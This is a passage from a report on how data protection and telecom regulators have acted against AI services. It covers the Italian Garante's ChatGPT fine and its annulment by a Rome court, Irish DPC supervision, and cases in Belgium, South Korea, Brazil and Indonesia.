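| **Maximum fine** | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2% of turnover in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per breach | 3% of total turnover since 2023; legislators have since backed 10% for the gravest cases |

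Brazil caps fines at 50 million reais, less than €10 million, which a large AI company would barely notice, so an order to suspend processing is the more serious threat there. South Korea's PIPA has a stricter test for legitimate interest than the GDPR. It requires the developer's interest to clearly outweigh that of the people whose data is used, whereas the GDPR also lets a developer proceed when the two are evenly balanced.

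### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One proposal, a new Article 88c of the GDPR, would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they develop and run AI. Others would allow some sensitive data in AI training and narrow the definition of personal data. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree before any of this becomes law.

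In April 2026, EU governments rejected the new article on using personal data for AI outright in their draft compromise, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had supported the article in February, on condition that it came with safeguards. The position that the Council agreed on 21 October brings it back as Article 88bis. The privacy campaign group noyb, led by Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans in its statement *AI* (2026), saying it would make processing for AI automatically lawful.

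*Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, suggests something less drastic. Companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, and people could object regardless of the company's legal basis. noyb is right that the safeguards mostly repeat duties companies already have. But the EDPB had already accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training, so the article would mainly stop an authority from arguing that training always requires consent. The authority could still find that a particular developer had used too much data or ignored people's reasonable expectations.

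The provision on sensitive data would probably change more, because it addresses the Court of Justice's ruling on mixed datasets. According to KIberblick, training material could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A developer could then copy the web without a single mention of someone's surgery making the whole collection unlawful.

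White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data. The Council also added a rule that pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace identifying details, is not personal data for a recipient who cannot work out who the people are. Companies might try to use this rule to argue that a model's weights are not personal data. It would not help them much if the model gives out someone's address, since anyone who types that person's name can get it.

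None of these changes was law in late 2026. The omnibus's separate provisions postponing AI Act deadlines had been in force since July, but the GDPR part still needed Parliament's agreement, and the political groups there remained far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament can begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that, and until they agree, authorities must judge AI training under the current GDPR.

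## What European data protection authorities have done about AI

Italy's Garante and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) account for most of Europe's action on AI under the current GDPR. The Garante issues public orders and fines. The DPC supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, and it usually tries to settle matters with them before they launch a product.

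### Italy's orders and fines

The Garante issued its first order against a chatbot in February 2023, eight weeks before it stopped ChatGPT. It ordered the American company Luka, which offers the chatbot Replika as a virtual friend, to stop processing the data of people in Italy because the app did not check ages and gave children unsuitable replies. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had identified no legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy notice and did nothing effective to keep children out. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind the chatbot. The Garante calls such products "relational" AI, and its overview of 2025 lists them among the most innovative fields it had dealt with (Garante Privacy, 2026). It is unclear whether Luka challenged the fine in court.

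The ChatGPT case took longer. On 11 April 2023 the Garante suspended its emergency order and gave OpenAI a list of things to do. Within weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced an age check. The Garante also wanted OpenAI to tell the Italian public, through all the main media by 15 May, how ChatGPT used personal data. It later concluded that OpenAI had not done so.

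In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for five violations. Three matched findings in its 2023 order, on the legal basis for training, the information given to people and the missing age check. The other two were failing to report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante and failing to run the information campaign. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content that the Garante would approve in advance.

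OpenAI neither paid the fine nor ran the campaign. Its court challenge automatically suspended the campaign order, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the court annulled the whole decision. The changes OpenAI made in the spring of 2023 are the only remaining result of the case.

The Garante's order against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, has fared better. In January 2025, after people had downloaded the app millions of times within days, the Garante stopped the two companies behind it from processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The order was still in force in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum described DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. The order applies only to the service,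 and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so an Italian firm can run a copy on its own computers.

In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company that runs Character.AI, €158,000. Users of the service, including minors, create virtual characters and chat with them. According to the news agency Radiocor, the Garante found gaps in the privacy notice and weaknesses in the protection of minors and the age checks. It also found that the company was late in completing its data protection impact assessment and appointing a representative in the EU. Radiocor did not report a ban or a challenge by the company.

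That last breach helps explain why Italy could act alone. The GDPR requires a foreign company to appoint a representative only if it has no establishment in the EU, and a company without an establishment has no lead authority.

### How the one-stop-shop works

The one-stop-shop applies to cross-border processing, which means processing by a company's offices in several member states, or by a single EU office if the processing substantially affects people in more than one member state. The authority in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment becomes its lead authority and single point of contact.

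Someone in Warsaw can complain to the Polish authority about a company based in Dublin, but the Polish authority passes the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the DPC rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute with a binding decision.

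Other authorities can act on their own in three situations:

- The case concerns only an establishment in their country, or substantially affects people only there.
- The lead authority decides not to handle the case.
- People's rights need urgent protection, in which case any authority concerned can take temporary measures on its own territory.

A company without an EU establishment has to deal with every national authority separately, and OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach and six days before the Garante's emergency order. The DPC recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. OpenAI followed Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok in moving its European data processing to Ireland, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory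 scrutiny*.

The Garante served its formal charges on 26 January 2024, twenty days before the recognition, and issued the fine more than eight months after the recognition.

### Why the Rome court annulled the OpenAI fine

OpenAI gave the Tribunale di Roma ten reasons to annul the fine. In judgment 4153/2026, delivered on 18 March 2026, the court accepted the first, that the Garante no longer had the authority to decide the case, and did not consider the other nine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models or should have checked its users' ages.

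In its defence, the Garante accepted that Ireland's DPC had become the lead authority, and it had sent the DPC its file on the breaches that were still going on. It kept those it considered complete before 15 February 2024, such as the failure to report the data breach. It argued that the rules in force when a company commits a breach determine who may punish it, and that OpenAI had no lead authority at that time. It also relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion on companies that change their main establishment, which says that the question of which authority is competent arises "mainly" with continuing breaches.

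The court rejected this for several reasons. "Mainly" does not mean "only", and the EDPB had merely observed that a company is more likely to move during a long breach than a short one. Under the same opinion, if a company gains an EU establishment during a case, the authority must transfer the case to the new lead authority unless it has already made a final decision. The Garante had not made one by February 2024.

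The court also saw practical problems with making jurisdiction depend on whether a breach was complete or continuing. A judge would have to examine the breach before deciding whether the authority could handle the case, and two authorities could end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here. On the rules in force at the time of the breach, the court pointed out that OpenAI's circumstances had changed but the law had not. The EDPB's opinion dealt with that kind of change in circumstances. Other authorities with open ChatGPT cases had already handed them to Ireland.

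The judgment's weak point is its reliance on the EDPB's opinion. The GDPR does not say what happens when a company acquires an establishment halfway through a case, and the court described the opinion as authoritative guidance, not a primary source of law. The court also made each side pay its own costs because the questions were new. A higher court could read the opinion differently.

The court's rule is easy to follow, but it gives a company under investigation a way out. The Garante took ten months to get from its emergency order to formal charges. If it had made a final decision before 15 February 2024, the later recognition of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary would have made no difference. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* takes a harsh view of this. Its accusation only partly fits OpenAI, which set up the subsidiary before the Garante acted. But another company could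 do deliberately what OpenAI may have done in the normal course of business. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) already describes the choice of country, and the speed of getting recognition there, as "a strategic lever for risk management".

It is uncertain whether Italy appealed. The day after the judgment, the Garante said that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons, which became available on 28 May. ADVANT Nctm's account of 17 June mentions no appeal and describes the Italian part of the case as closed "for now".

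The judgment leaves the Garante free to act against companies with no EU establishment, such as Character Technologies. It also does not affect the EU's ePrivacy directive, which protects information stored on people's phones and has no one-stop-shop. The Garante relied on that law in November 2026, when it fined Meta €805 million because the Facebook app for Android had looked through users' photo galleries to suggest pictures to post, without asking for specific consent. Meta argued that the case belonged to Ireland, but the Garante rejected the argument, according to imgpress' *Facebook* (2026).

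The Meta case did not concern AI training, and Meta denies using the pictures for that purpose. But the Garante reserved the right to investigate a newer feature that processes gallery content on Meta's servers. By the same logic, it could act against an AI assistant that reads the files on someone's phone without proper consent, wherever in the EU the developer is headquartered.

### What Ireland has done with the OpenAI cases

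ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to take up the breaches that the Garante alleged, since the Rome court did not rule on them. There is no sign yet of an Irish decision on those breaches, but one complaint about OpenAI has reached a conclusion in Ireland.

In June 2023 a person asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used to train its models, and for the legal basis for using it. They found the reply unsatisfactory and complained to the Dutch data protection authority in October. The Dutch authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in April 2024, and the DPC wrote to OpenAI that September. According to its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), the DPC thought the dispute suitable for a settlement because a consumer had tried to use a legal right against a service provider and there was an obvious solution.

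OpenAI supplied the data it held on the complainant and explained how it trained its models. The complainant was still dissatisfied and objected to the use of their data for training. OpenAI replied that its training data was not indexed by person. It said it could search for an identifier such as an email address, but that this would not find everything the data contained about someone. It said it had searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter their verified details out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

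The DPC asked the complainant to get in touch if this was not enough. It heard nothing more, treated the complaint as withdrawn and closed the case in May 2025, nineteen months after the complaint. The complainant had got most of what a single person could get, but the DPC did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for the training, one of the complainant's original questions.

### Ireland's talks with companies

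Most of the Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) work on AI is what it calls supervision, which is separate from complaints and formal inquiries. A company tells the DPC about a product it is planning and provides documents such as its risk assessment. The DPC asks questions and makes recommendations, which the company can act on before it launches. In its September 2026 report, the DPC compared this to a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new products under a regulator's oversight.

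Meta's AI training is the best-documented example. In June 2024, after intensive talks with the DPC, Meta paused its plan to train language models on public posts by adults in the EU on Facebook and Instagram. During the pause, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, measures to remove identifying details from the data and filters on the model's answers. The Cross-Border Data Forum thinks the new conditions were very different from Meta's original plan. That is true of the safeguards, but Meta still trained its models on the public posts of people who had not objected.

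X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, was less cooperative. In August 2024 the DPC applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. No lead authority had used such powers in an AI case before. X agreed to stop the processing permanently, and the proceedings ended in September without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of EU users' data for AI training. In February 2026 it opened another, into sexualised images made with Grok.

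The September 2026 report covers supervision by the Data Protection Commission (DPC) from 2021 to 2025. In that time the DPC dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services, according to its release announcing the report (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The products included language models, facial recognition, age checks and recommendation systems, and the companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, X and DeepSeek. Most of these contacts led to recommendations. The DPC says it secured significant improvements in companies' legal bases, their openness with users, the amount of data they collected and their protection of children.

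Openness was the most common subject, involved in 72% of supervision decisions according to Woollacott (2026), *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Companies sometimes had an understandable reason for saying little. For example, criminals who know how a fraud detector works may be able to avoid it. The DPC says that telling people afterwards does not excuse a company from telling them before it processes their data.

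Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner at the DPC, said in May 2026 that AI accounted for a quarter of all the DPC's contacts with companies and other organisations that control data, and that 79% of those AI contacts concerned generative AI, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* gives the total for 2025 as 1,222 supervision contacts, 498 of them with multinational technology companies. The DPC initiated 57% of these.

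These figures measure how busy the DPC is, but are a poor guide to how many products changed. The Data Protection Commission's latest statement on AI, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026), is more specific. Companies now offer AI agents that people can connect to their email and direct messages. The statement reports that several companies had planned to train their models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from those messages, but promised not to after talks with the DPC.

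The DPC was particularly concerned about people who write to someone who uses an AI agent. These people have not agreed to anything and probably do not know that the agent can read their messages. The DPC said that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, a much firmer position than it took on public posts. Several companies also promised not to train on sensitive data such as health information, but talks on that and other issues continue. The DPC has not named the companies.

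The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which is outside the EU system, has obtained similar results. Stan (2026) reported in October, in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, that ten AI developers had changed their data practices at the ICO's request.

### Belgium's order on training with users' chats

Belgium's data protection authority took formal action in November 2026 on a complaint about an app that lets people create their own chatbots. The question was whether the company could use their conversations to train its models. The authority has not named the company.

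It decided that the company could rely on legitimate interest to train on ordinary conversations, because improving the chatbots' answers was a legitimate aim, the training was necessary for it, users could reasonably expect the training, and the company had put safeguards in place. Training on sensitive messages required explicit consent, which the company had not obtained. The company had also told users too little about both kinds of training, although it corrected its privacy policy on ordinary data during the case.

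The Autorité de protection des données reprimanded the company and gave it four months to comply. If it does not, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of the two remaining breaches, according to the authority's announcement, *L'APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*. A year's delay on both would cost the company €730,000, more than four times the fine on Character Technologies. The parties had 30 days to appeal, so the order was not yet final in early December.

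The order may be difficult to carry out because people do not label their messages as sensitive. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe, for example, may mention their diabetes. The company will have to detect such messages and leave them out of training, or ask all its users for explicit consent. If it cannot separate sensitive messages from the rest, the Court of Justice's ruling on mixed datasets suggests that it would need an exception, such as explicit consent, for the whole collection.

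### How much has Europe enforced?

In 2023 authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT. After the Italian fine, a representative of another country's authority said that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would soon appear, but it never did. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's article on the Rome judgment, subtitled "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", the Italian decision was the only final one in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period, from November 2022 to March 2023.

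The count in the article's subtitle was too low even in March 2026, if it was meant to cover all enforcement against generative AI. The Garante had fined Luka the year before, and the article mentions the continuing ban on DeepSeek. The fine on Character Technologies and the Belgian order came later. The article also suggests that the political mood against regulation may have made authorities more cautious. That may be so, but the one-stop-shop is enough to explain the ChatGPT cases, since several authorities sent their files to Ireland once OpenAI had an establishment there.

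More than three years after the Garante's order, no European authority has a standing decision on the hardest question, whether OpenAI could lawfully train its models on personal data from the web. The Belgian decision comes closest, but it deals with users' own conversations, which a chatbot company can more easily justify using than web pages about people who have never used its product. Developers have the EDPB's general opinion, but no decided case shows how an authority would apply it to a large model. The courts have added to the uncertainty. Days before the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, though the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

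The authorities' defence is that they got companies to change products without issuing final decisions, and there is good evidence for this in individual cases. OpenAI added an opt-out in 2023, Meta delayed its training by almost a year and added safeguards, and X stopped using the posts. The promises about AI agents matter more, because the companies gave up a planned use of private messages altogether.

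There is less evidence that supervision works across all 180 products. The DPC is describing its own results, and outsiders cannot check a company's promise if they do not know which company made it. A recommendation to one developer also does not bind its competitors. Talks work only when the regulator can take stronger action. X stopped only after the DPC had gone to court, and Italy obtained changes to ChatGPT after an order had taken the product offline. If companies came to expect courts to annul any fine, they would have less reason to follow the DPC's advice.

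For AI training, though, early intervention has an advantage over a later fine, because personal data is hard to remove from a finished model. OpenAI told the Dutch complainant that it could not even find everything about one person in its training data. The DPC obtained its promises on private messages within weeks, while the Garante took nineteen months to get from its first order to a fine on OpenAI, long after the company had trained its models.

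## What data protection authorities outside Europe have done about AI

The EU's one-stop-shop does not apply elsewhere, so a company cannot move a case from outside the EU to Dublin by opening an office there. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) fined a chatbot company almost two years before Italy's Garante stopped ChatGPT. Six days after a consumer group complained, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, stopped Meta from training AI on people's posts.

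### The Iruda fine

Iruda, a Korean chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old student, drew more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within a month of its release. In early January 2021, users complained that it insulted ethnic minorities, gay people and disabled people, and the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) opened an investigation on 12 January. Korean privacy law covers the private messages used to train Iruda, but it does not regulate offensive views in a chatbot's replies.

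The developer, ScatterLab, had collected the messages from KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service, through two older apps, Text At and Science of Love. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, ScatterLab trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database from which Iruda picked its replies, so someone chatting with Iruda could receive a sentence that a real woman had sent to a friend.

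People who logged in to the older apps had accepted terms that mentioned "New Service Development". The PIPC decided that users could not have guessed from those words that their messages would be used in a chatbot, so ScatterLab did not have their explicit consent. It found eight violations in all. ScatterLab had also published AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub along with 1,431 messages that revealed first names, places and relationships. Its services had no age check and had collected data on more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

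On 28 April 2021 the PIPC imposed corrective orders and payments totalling 103.3 million won (then about $92,900), or about 15 US cents for each person whose messages ScatterLab had used. Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* divides the total into a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million. ScatterLab promised to carry out the orders. The PIPC's chairman, Jong-in Yoon, said that even the experts had disagreed about the case. All of the violations in the Future of Privacy Forum's account concern how ScatterLab obtained and shared data. If the company had asked for consent properly, the PIPC would have had little basis for acting on the chatbot's insults.

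### The ChatGPT leak in South Korea

The March 2023 leak that led to the Italian order against ChatGPT also exposed the data of 687 people in South Korea. For nine hours, a bug in open-source software that OpenAI used let some users see subscribers' names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. The PIPC opened an investigation on its own initiative that month, after OpenAI announced the leak and the media reported it, according to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*.

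On 26 July 2023, South Korea's PIPC fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, roughly $3,000, for failing to report the breach as the law requires. According to Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI*, the PIPC also formally recommended that OpenAI prevent another leak, comply with Korean privacy law and cooperate with later monitoring. Italy's Garante penalised OpenAI for the same failure sixteen months later.

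A March 2023 amendment gave the PIPC a more useful tool, the preventive inspection, which the law firm Hwawoo (2023) describes as a way to deal with privacy problems before they do harm. The PIPC used it to examine six large AI services over about five months, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and in 2024 recommended protective measures to the major providers. It then expected newcomers to meet the same standard, so its advice to a few companies also influenced later competitors.

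### DeepSeek's suspension and return

The PIPC sent DeepSeek an official inquiry on 31 January 2025, the day after the Garante's order. DeepSeek had denied that EU law applied to it, but it appointed a local representative in South Korea on 10 February and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law when it launched worldwide.

Because repairs would take time, the PIPC recommended that DeepSeek withdraw the app until it had made them. DeepSeek stopped new downloads on the evening of 15 February. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025) reports that people who already had the app could keep using it and that the website stayed open. The PIPC could only ask users not to type in personal information.

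The PIPC published the results of its inspection on 24 April. DeepSeek had been sending what users typed, without their consent, to Volcano, a Chinese cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek had published its privacy policy only in Chinese and English. Users could not opt out of having their conversations used for training. DeepSeek said it did not collect data from children under 14, but it never checked users' ages. The PIPC estimated that the transfers might have affected about 1.5 million users, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

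DeepSeek had fixed some of this during the inspection. It wrote a Korean privacy policy, added an age check and an opt-out from training, and stopped sending users' conversations to Volcano. Radio Free Asia dates that last change to 10 April, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* dates it to 10 March. On either date, existing users' conversations had kept reaching Volcano for at least three weeks after the app left the Korean app stores.

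The PIPC dealt with the remaining problems through recommendations. A "correction recommendation" covers a clear violation, and a company that accepts one within ten days must follow it as if it were an order. The PIPC used this type for the legal basis of overseas transfers, the deletion of conversations already sent to Volcano, and the Korean privacy policy. An "improvement recommendation" covers weaknesses that may not be illegal, such as those in general security. DeepSeek had 60 days to report on both, and the PIPC planned to check its progress at least twice.

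Downloads resumed on 28 April, ten weeks after they stopped. The new policy named four foreign recipients of users' data, three in China and one in the United States, and let users refuse the transfers. But an official admitted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* that the PIPC had not yet confirmed that Volcano had deleted the old conversations. The case ended on 27 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*.

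*DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) contrasts this cooperation with the Italian ban. Korean users got the app back with better terms, while it stayed out of Italy. The reason DeepSeek treated the two authorities so differently is less clear. Andrews suggests in *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances* that the PIPC may have had more leverage because DeepSeek had a representative in the country. But DeepSeek chose to appoint one, so the appointment was probably more a result of its willingness to cooperate than a cause of it. Regulators that copy the Korean approach can't assume that a company will want to stay in their market.

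### Brazil's order against Meta

In June 2024, while its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts was on hold, Meta went ahead with AI training in Brazil, where Facebook had 102 million active users. A new privacy policy took effect there on 26 June. Meta had told Europeans about its plan by email and in its apps, but it did not notify users in Brazil individually. Many Brazilians learned about the plan from press reports that followed the European controversy.

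On the day Meta's policy took effect, the consumer association Idec complained to the ANPD, the national consumer secretariat and the competition authority. Idec's *Utilização compulsória de dados de consumidores para treinamento de inteligência artificial* (2024) argued that training AI is a means, not a purpose, so Meta had not explained what it wanted the data for. It also argued that photographs contain biometric data, which Brazilian law does not allow companies to use on the basis of legitimate interest.

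On 2 July, the ANPD ordered Meta to stop the training or face a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. The ANPD had told journalists on 19 June that it would question Meta, and it formally opened the inspection on its own initiative. The ANPD (2025) later confirmed in a technical note that it had received Idec's complaint before the order.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the four violations that the ANPD thought likely:

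- Meta relied on legitimate interest, although posts can reveal sensitive matters such as politics, religion or sexuality. Even for ordinary data, people who had posted for friends and family, sometimes years earlier, could not have expected this use.
- It had not told Brazilians clearly about the change.
- Brazilians needed eight steps to reach the form for refusing, more than Europeans did.
- It had not shown how the training served the best interests of children, as Brazilian law requires when a company uses their data.

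Ronaldo Lemos, of the Institute of Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, told Fortune (2024) that the decision would very likely encourage other companies to be less open about their use of data. His concern was reasonable, because a company that discloses how it uses data for training is easier to investigate. But one of the ANPD's main objections was that Meta had told Brazilians less than it told Europeans, so more openness would have helped Meta.

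Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the ANPD refused, because Meta had promised safeguards without giving dates or showing that any were in place. But it gave Meta five more working days to prove that it had stopped, because it accepted that confirming this sooner was technically unfeasible.

The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after 59 days, once Meta had submitted a detailed plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the new processing began, and to make it easier to refuse, including for people without an account. It also agreed to replace identifying details in the data before training and to protect the data against attempts to identify people again. Meta began sending the notices on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024). The ANPD still barred Meta from training on the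 data of anyone under 18.

The daily fine was too small to explain why Meta complied. A full year of it would have come to about 18 million reais, and Meta had more to lose from a long ban in one of its biggest markets.

The ANPD left the main legal question, whether legitimate interest can justify training on public posts at all, for its full inspection, which was still open in 2025. It is also unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' data before the order, what would happen to a model trained on that data, and how Meta identifies posts by minors who lie about their age. The 2025 technical note on outside groups' participation in such cases let complainants such as Idec join, but normally with a single submission and without access to confidential documents.

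### The ANPD becomes an agency

In September 2025 the Brazilian government turned the ANPD from an "authority" into a regulatory agency with the same initials, and a new law on children's safety online expanded its duties. The ANPD (2025) records in its revised regulatory agenda that a decree of 17 September made it responsible for protecting children and adolescents in digital environments. Two further decrees in May 2026 gave it powers to regulate, inspect and punish internet platforms. Its first monitoring under these decrees, planned for June and July, also covered AI-based services and app stores, according to the ANPD (2026).

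The ANPD's jurisdiction therefore no longer depends entirely on personal data. It can now look at how a platform treats children even when nobody complains about their data. The Senate's version of the AI bill would go further and make the agency the coordinator of AI supervision, and it has wanted such a role for some time. On the day of the Meta order, its director Miriam Wimmer said the ANPD could oversee AI in Brazil because the subject is so close to data protection, Congresso em Foco reported.

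### Japan, Hong Kong, Kenya and Nigeria

Some authorities have only issued warnings or advice. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI on 2 June 2023, the same day it published general advice on using generative AI. It told the company not to collect sensitive information without consent and to explain in Japanese how it used people's data. The warning came with no fine or binding order, so it does not make the commission an accidental enforcer.

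In May 2026, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner finished checking 60 organisations that use AI, its third round of checks since 2024, according to PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026). The announcement describes the checks partly as support for the government's policy of promoting AI. Planned checks like these, and the PIPC's inspection of six services, are useful because most of the Korean and Brazilian cases began with a scandal, a leak or a complaint. Vincenzo Tiani of the Future of Privacy Forum told Andrews that authorities have too little time and money to investigate every new product, so they need consumer groups and the media to alert them.

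Kenya and Nigeria have data protection authorities but no AI statute in force. It is unclear whether either authority has taken formal action against an AI product. Both countries are drafting duties for AI developers that are among the most demanding Schwab and colleagues found. Until those drafts become law, a Kenyan or Nigerian whose chatbot conversations leaked would have to turn mainly to the data protection authority.

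People in these countries can't assume they will benefit from what other regulators achieve. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that companies can easily vary AI compliance from one country to another, because the model stays the same and only the documents around it change. Meta's behaviour in 2024 fits this argument well, since Europeans got an email and Brazilians did not. But if a developer changes the training itself by removing identifying details beforehand, everyone who uses the model benefits, including people in countries whose regulators did nothing.

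### Speed, fines and findings

| Case | Time to first measure | First measure | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Iruda, 2021** | 106 days from the start of the investigation | Fine and corrective orders | 103.3 million won |
| **ChatGPT leak, 2023** | 128 days from the leak | Fine and recommendations | 3.6 million won |
| **DeepSeek, 2025** | 15 days from the inquiry | Recommendation to withdraw the app, which DeepSeek accepted | None |
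| **Meta, 2024** | 6 days from the complaint | Order to stop training | None, but 50,000 reais a day for disobeying |

Both authorities acted fastest when they sought a temporary suspension. The ANPD needed only strong signs of a violation and a risk of serious harm to order one, whereas the PIPC had to establish violations before it could fine anyone. The suspensions also affected the products more. Meta changed its terms to resume a training programme and DeepSeek did so to resume a service, while OpenAI's Korean fine was too small to matter to its finances.

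The PIPC can impose much larger fines than it did in the Iruda and ChatGPT cases. In 2026 it fined the online retailer Coupang a record 624.7 billion won for data breaches, about 6,000 times the Iruda fine. The ChatGPT fine was small because it was for late reporting of a leak that affected 687 people in South Korea. The PIPC decided the Iruda case before legislators raised the maximum fine in 2023. It has not yet fined a large AI developer for how it trains its models.

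The PIPC reports that companies comply with most of its orders and recommendations. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025), companies had carried out, or submitted plans to carry out, 103 of the 108 corrective orders, recommendations and publication orders due in the first half of 2025. That figure comes from the PIPC itself, covers all kinds of business and counts plans as compliance.

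These cases repeatedly involved consent, notices and children's data. Neither authority's published findings on DeepSeek or Meta addressed whether a model gives dangerous instructions or deceives its users. The ANPD came closer in 2026, when its technical note on Grok named the ability to imitate real people as a risk, but it tied that risk to the use of their personal data.

In January 2025 South Korea's data protection authority, the PIPC, ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to have enough money in their accounts. Alipay had built the model with data on 40 million users of the payment company Kakao Pay, and Apple used the scores, all without the users' knowledge or consent. The PIPC also penalised Kakao Pay and Apple. The IAPP considers this the PIPC's most striking step so far. The PIPC ordered the model destroyed because Kakao Pay had unlawfully sent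 the data abroad, so its reasoning would not apply to an equally intrusive model built on lawfully obtained data.

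## How telecom law reaches an AI service

A telecom regulator can act against an AI service without finding any personal data in it, because its jurisdiction depends on how the service reaches people. Four kinds of communications law can give it jurisdiction: registration duties for online services, offences for what people send over a network, rules on telephone calls, and safety duties for online platforms. Each applies under different conditions, so a chatbot covered by one country's law may not be covered by another's.

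### Registration in Indonesia

Indonesia requires companies to register before they offer online services to the public. The duty comes from the Electronic Information and Transactions Law of 2008, and a ministerial regulation of 2020 sets out the details. The regulation applies to private "electronic system operators", including search engines and services that supply text, sound or images. Foreign companies that serve people in Indonesia must register too, so the rules cover a chatbot even if its developer has no office or server there.

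The ministry in charge can block a service whose operator has not registered, as it did with PayPal, Yahoo and the video game store Steam in July 2022. Registered operators must also keep prohibited content, such as pornography, off their services. They normally have 24 hours to obey a removal order from the ministry, or four hours in urgent cases, and the ministry can block a service that does not comply.

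Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs is a border case because it is part of the government. Indonesia had a separate telecom regulatory body until the president abolished it in 2020. The ministry does the work of a telecom regulator, since it supervises both networks and online services. It also meets the conditions for an accidental enforcer because it uses powers older than today's chatbots and blocked Grok in January 2026, when Indonesia had no dedicated AI regulator.

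Indonesia's telecom regulator faces fewer checks on its decisions than an EU regulator, which may not take instructions from a minister. In Indonesia, the minister issues the regulation and also heads the body that decides who has broken it. A company that objects to a block has to go to court after the block has started.

### Offences over a network in Malaysia

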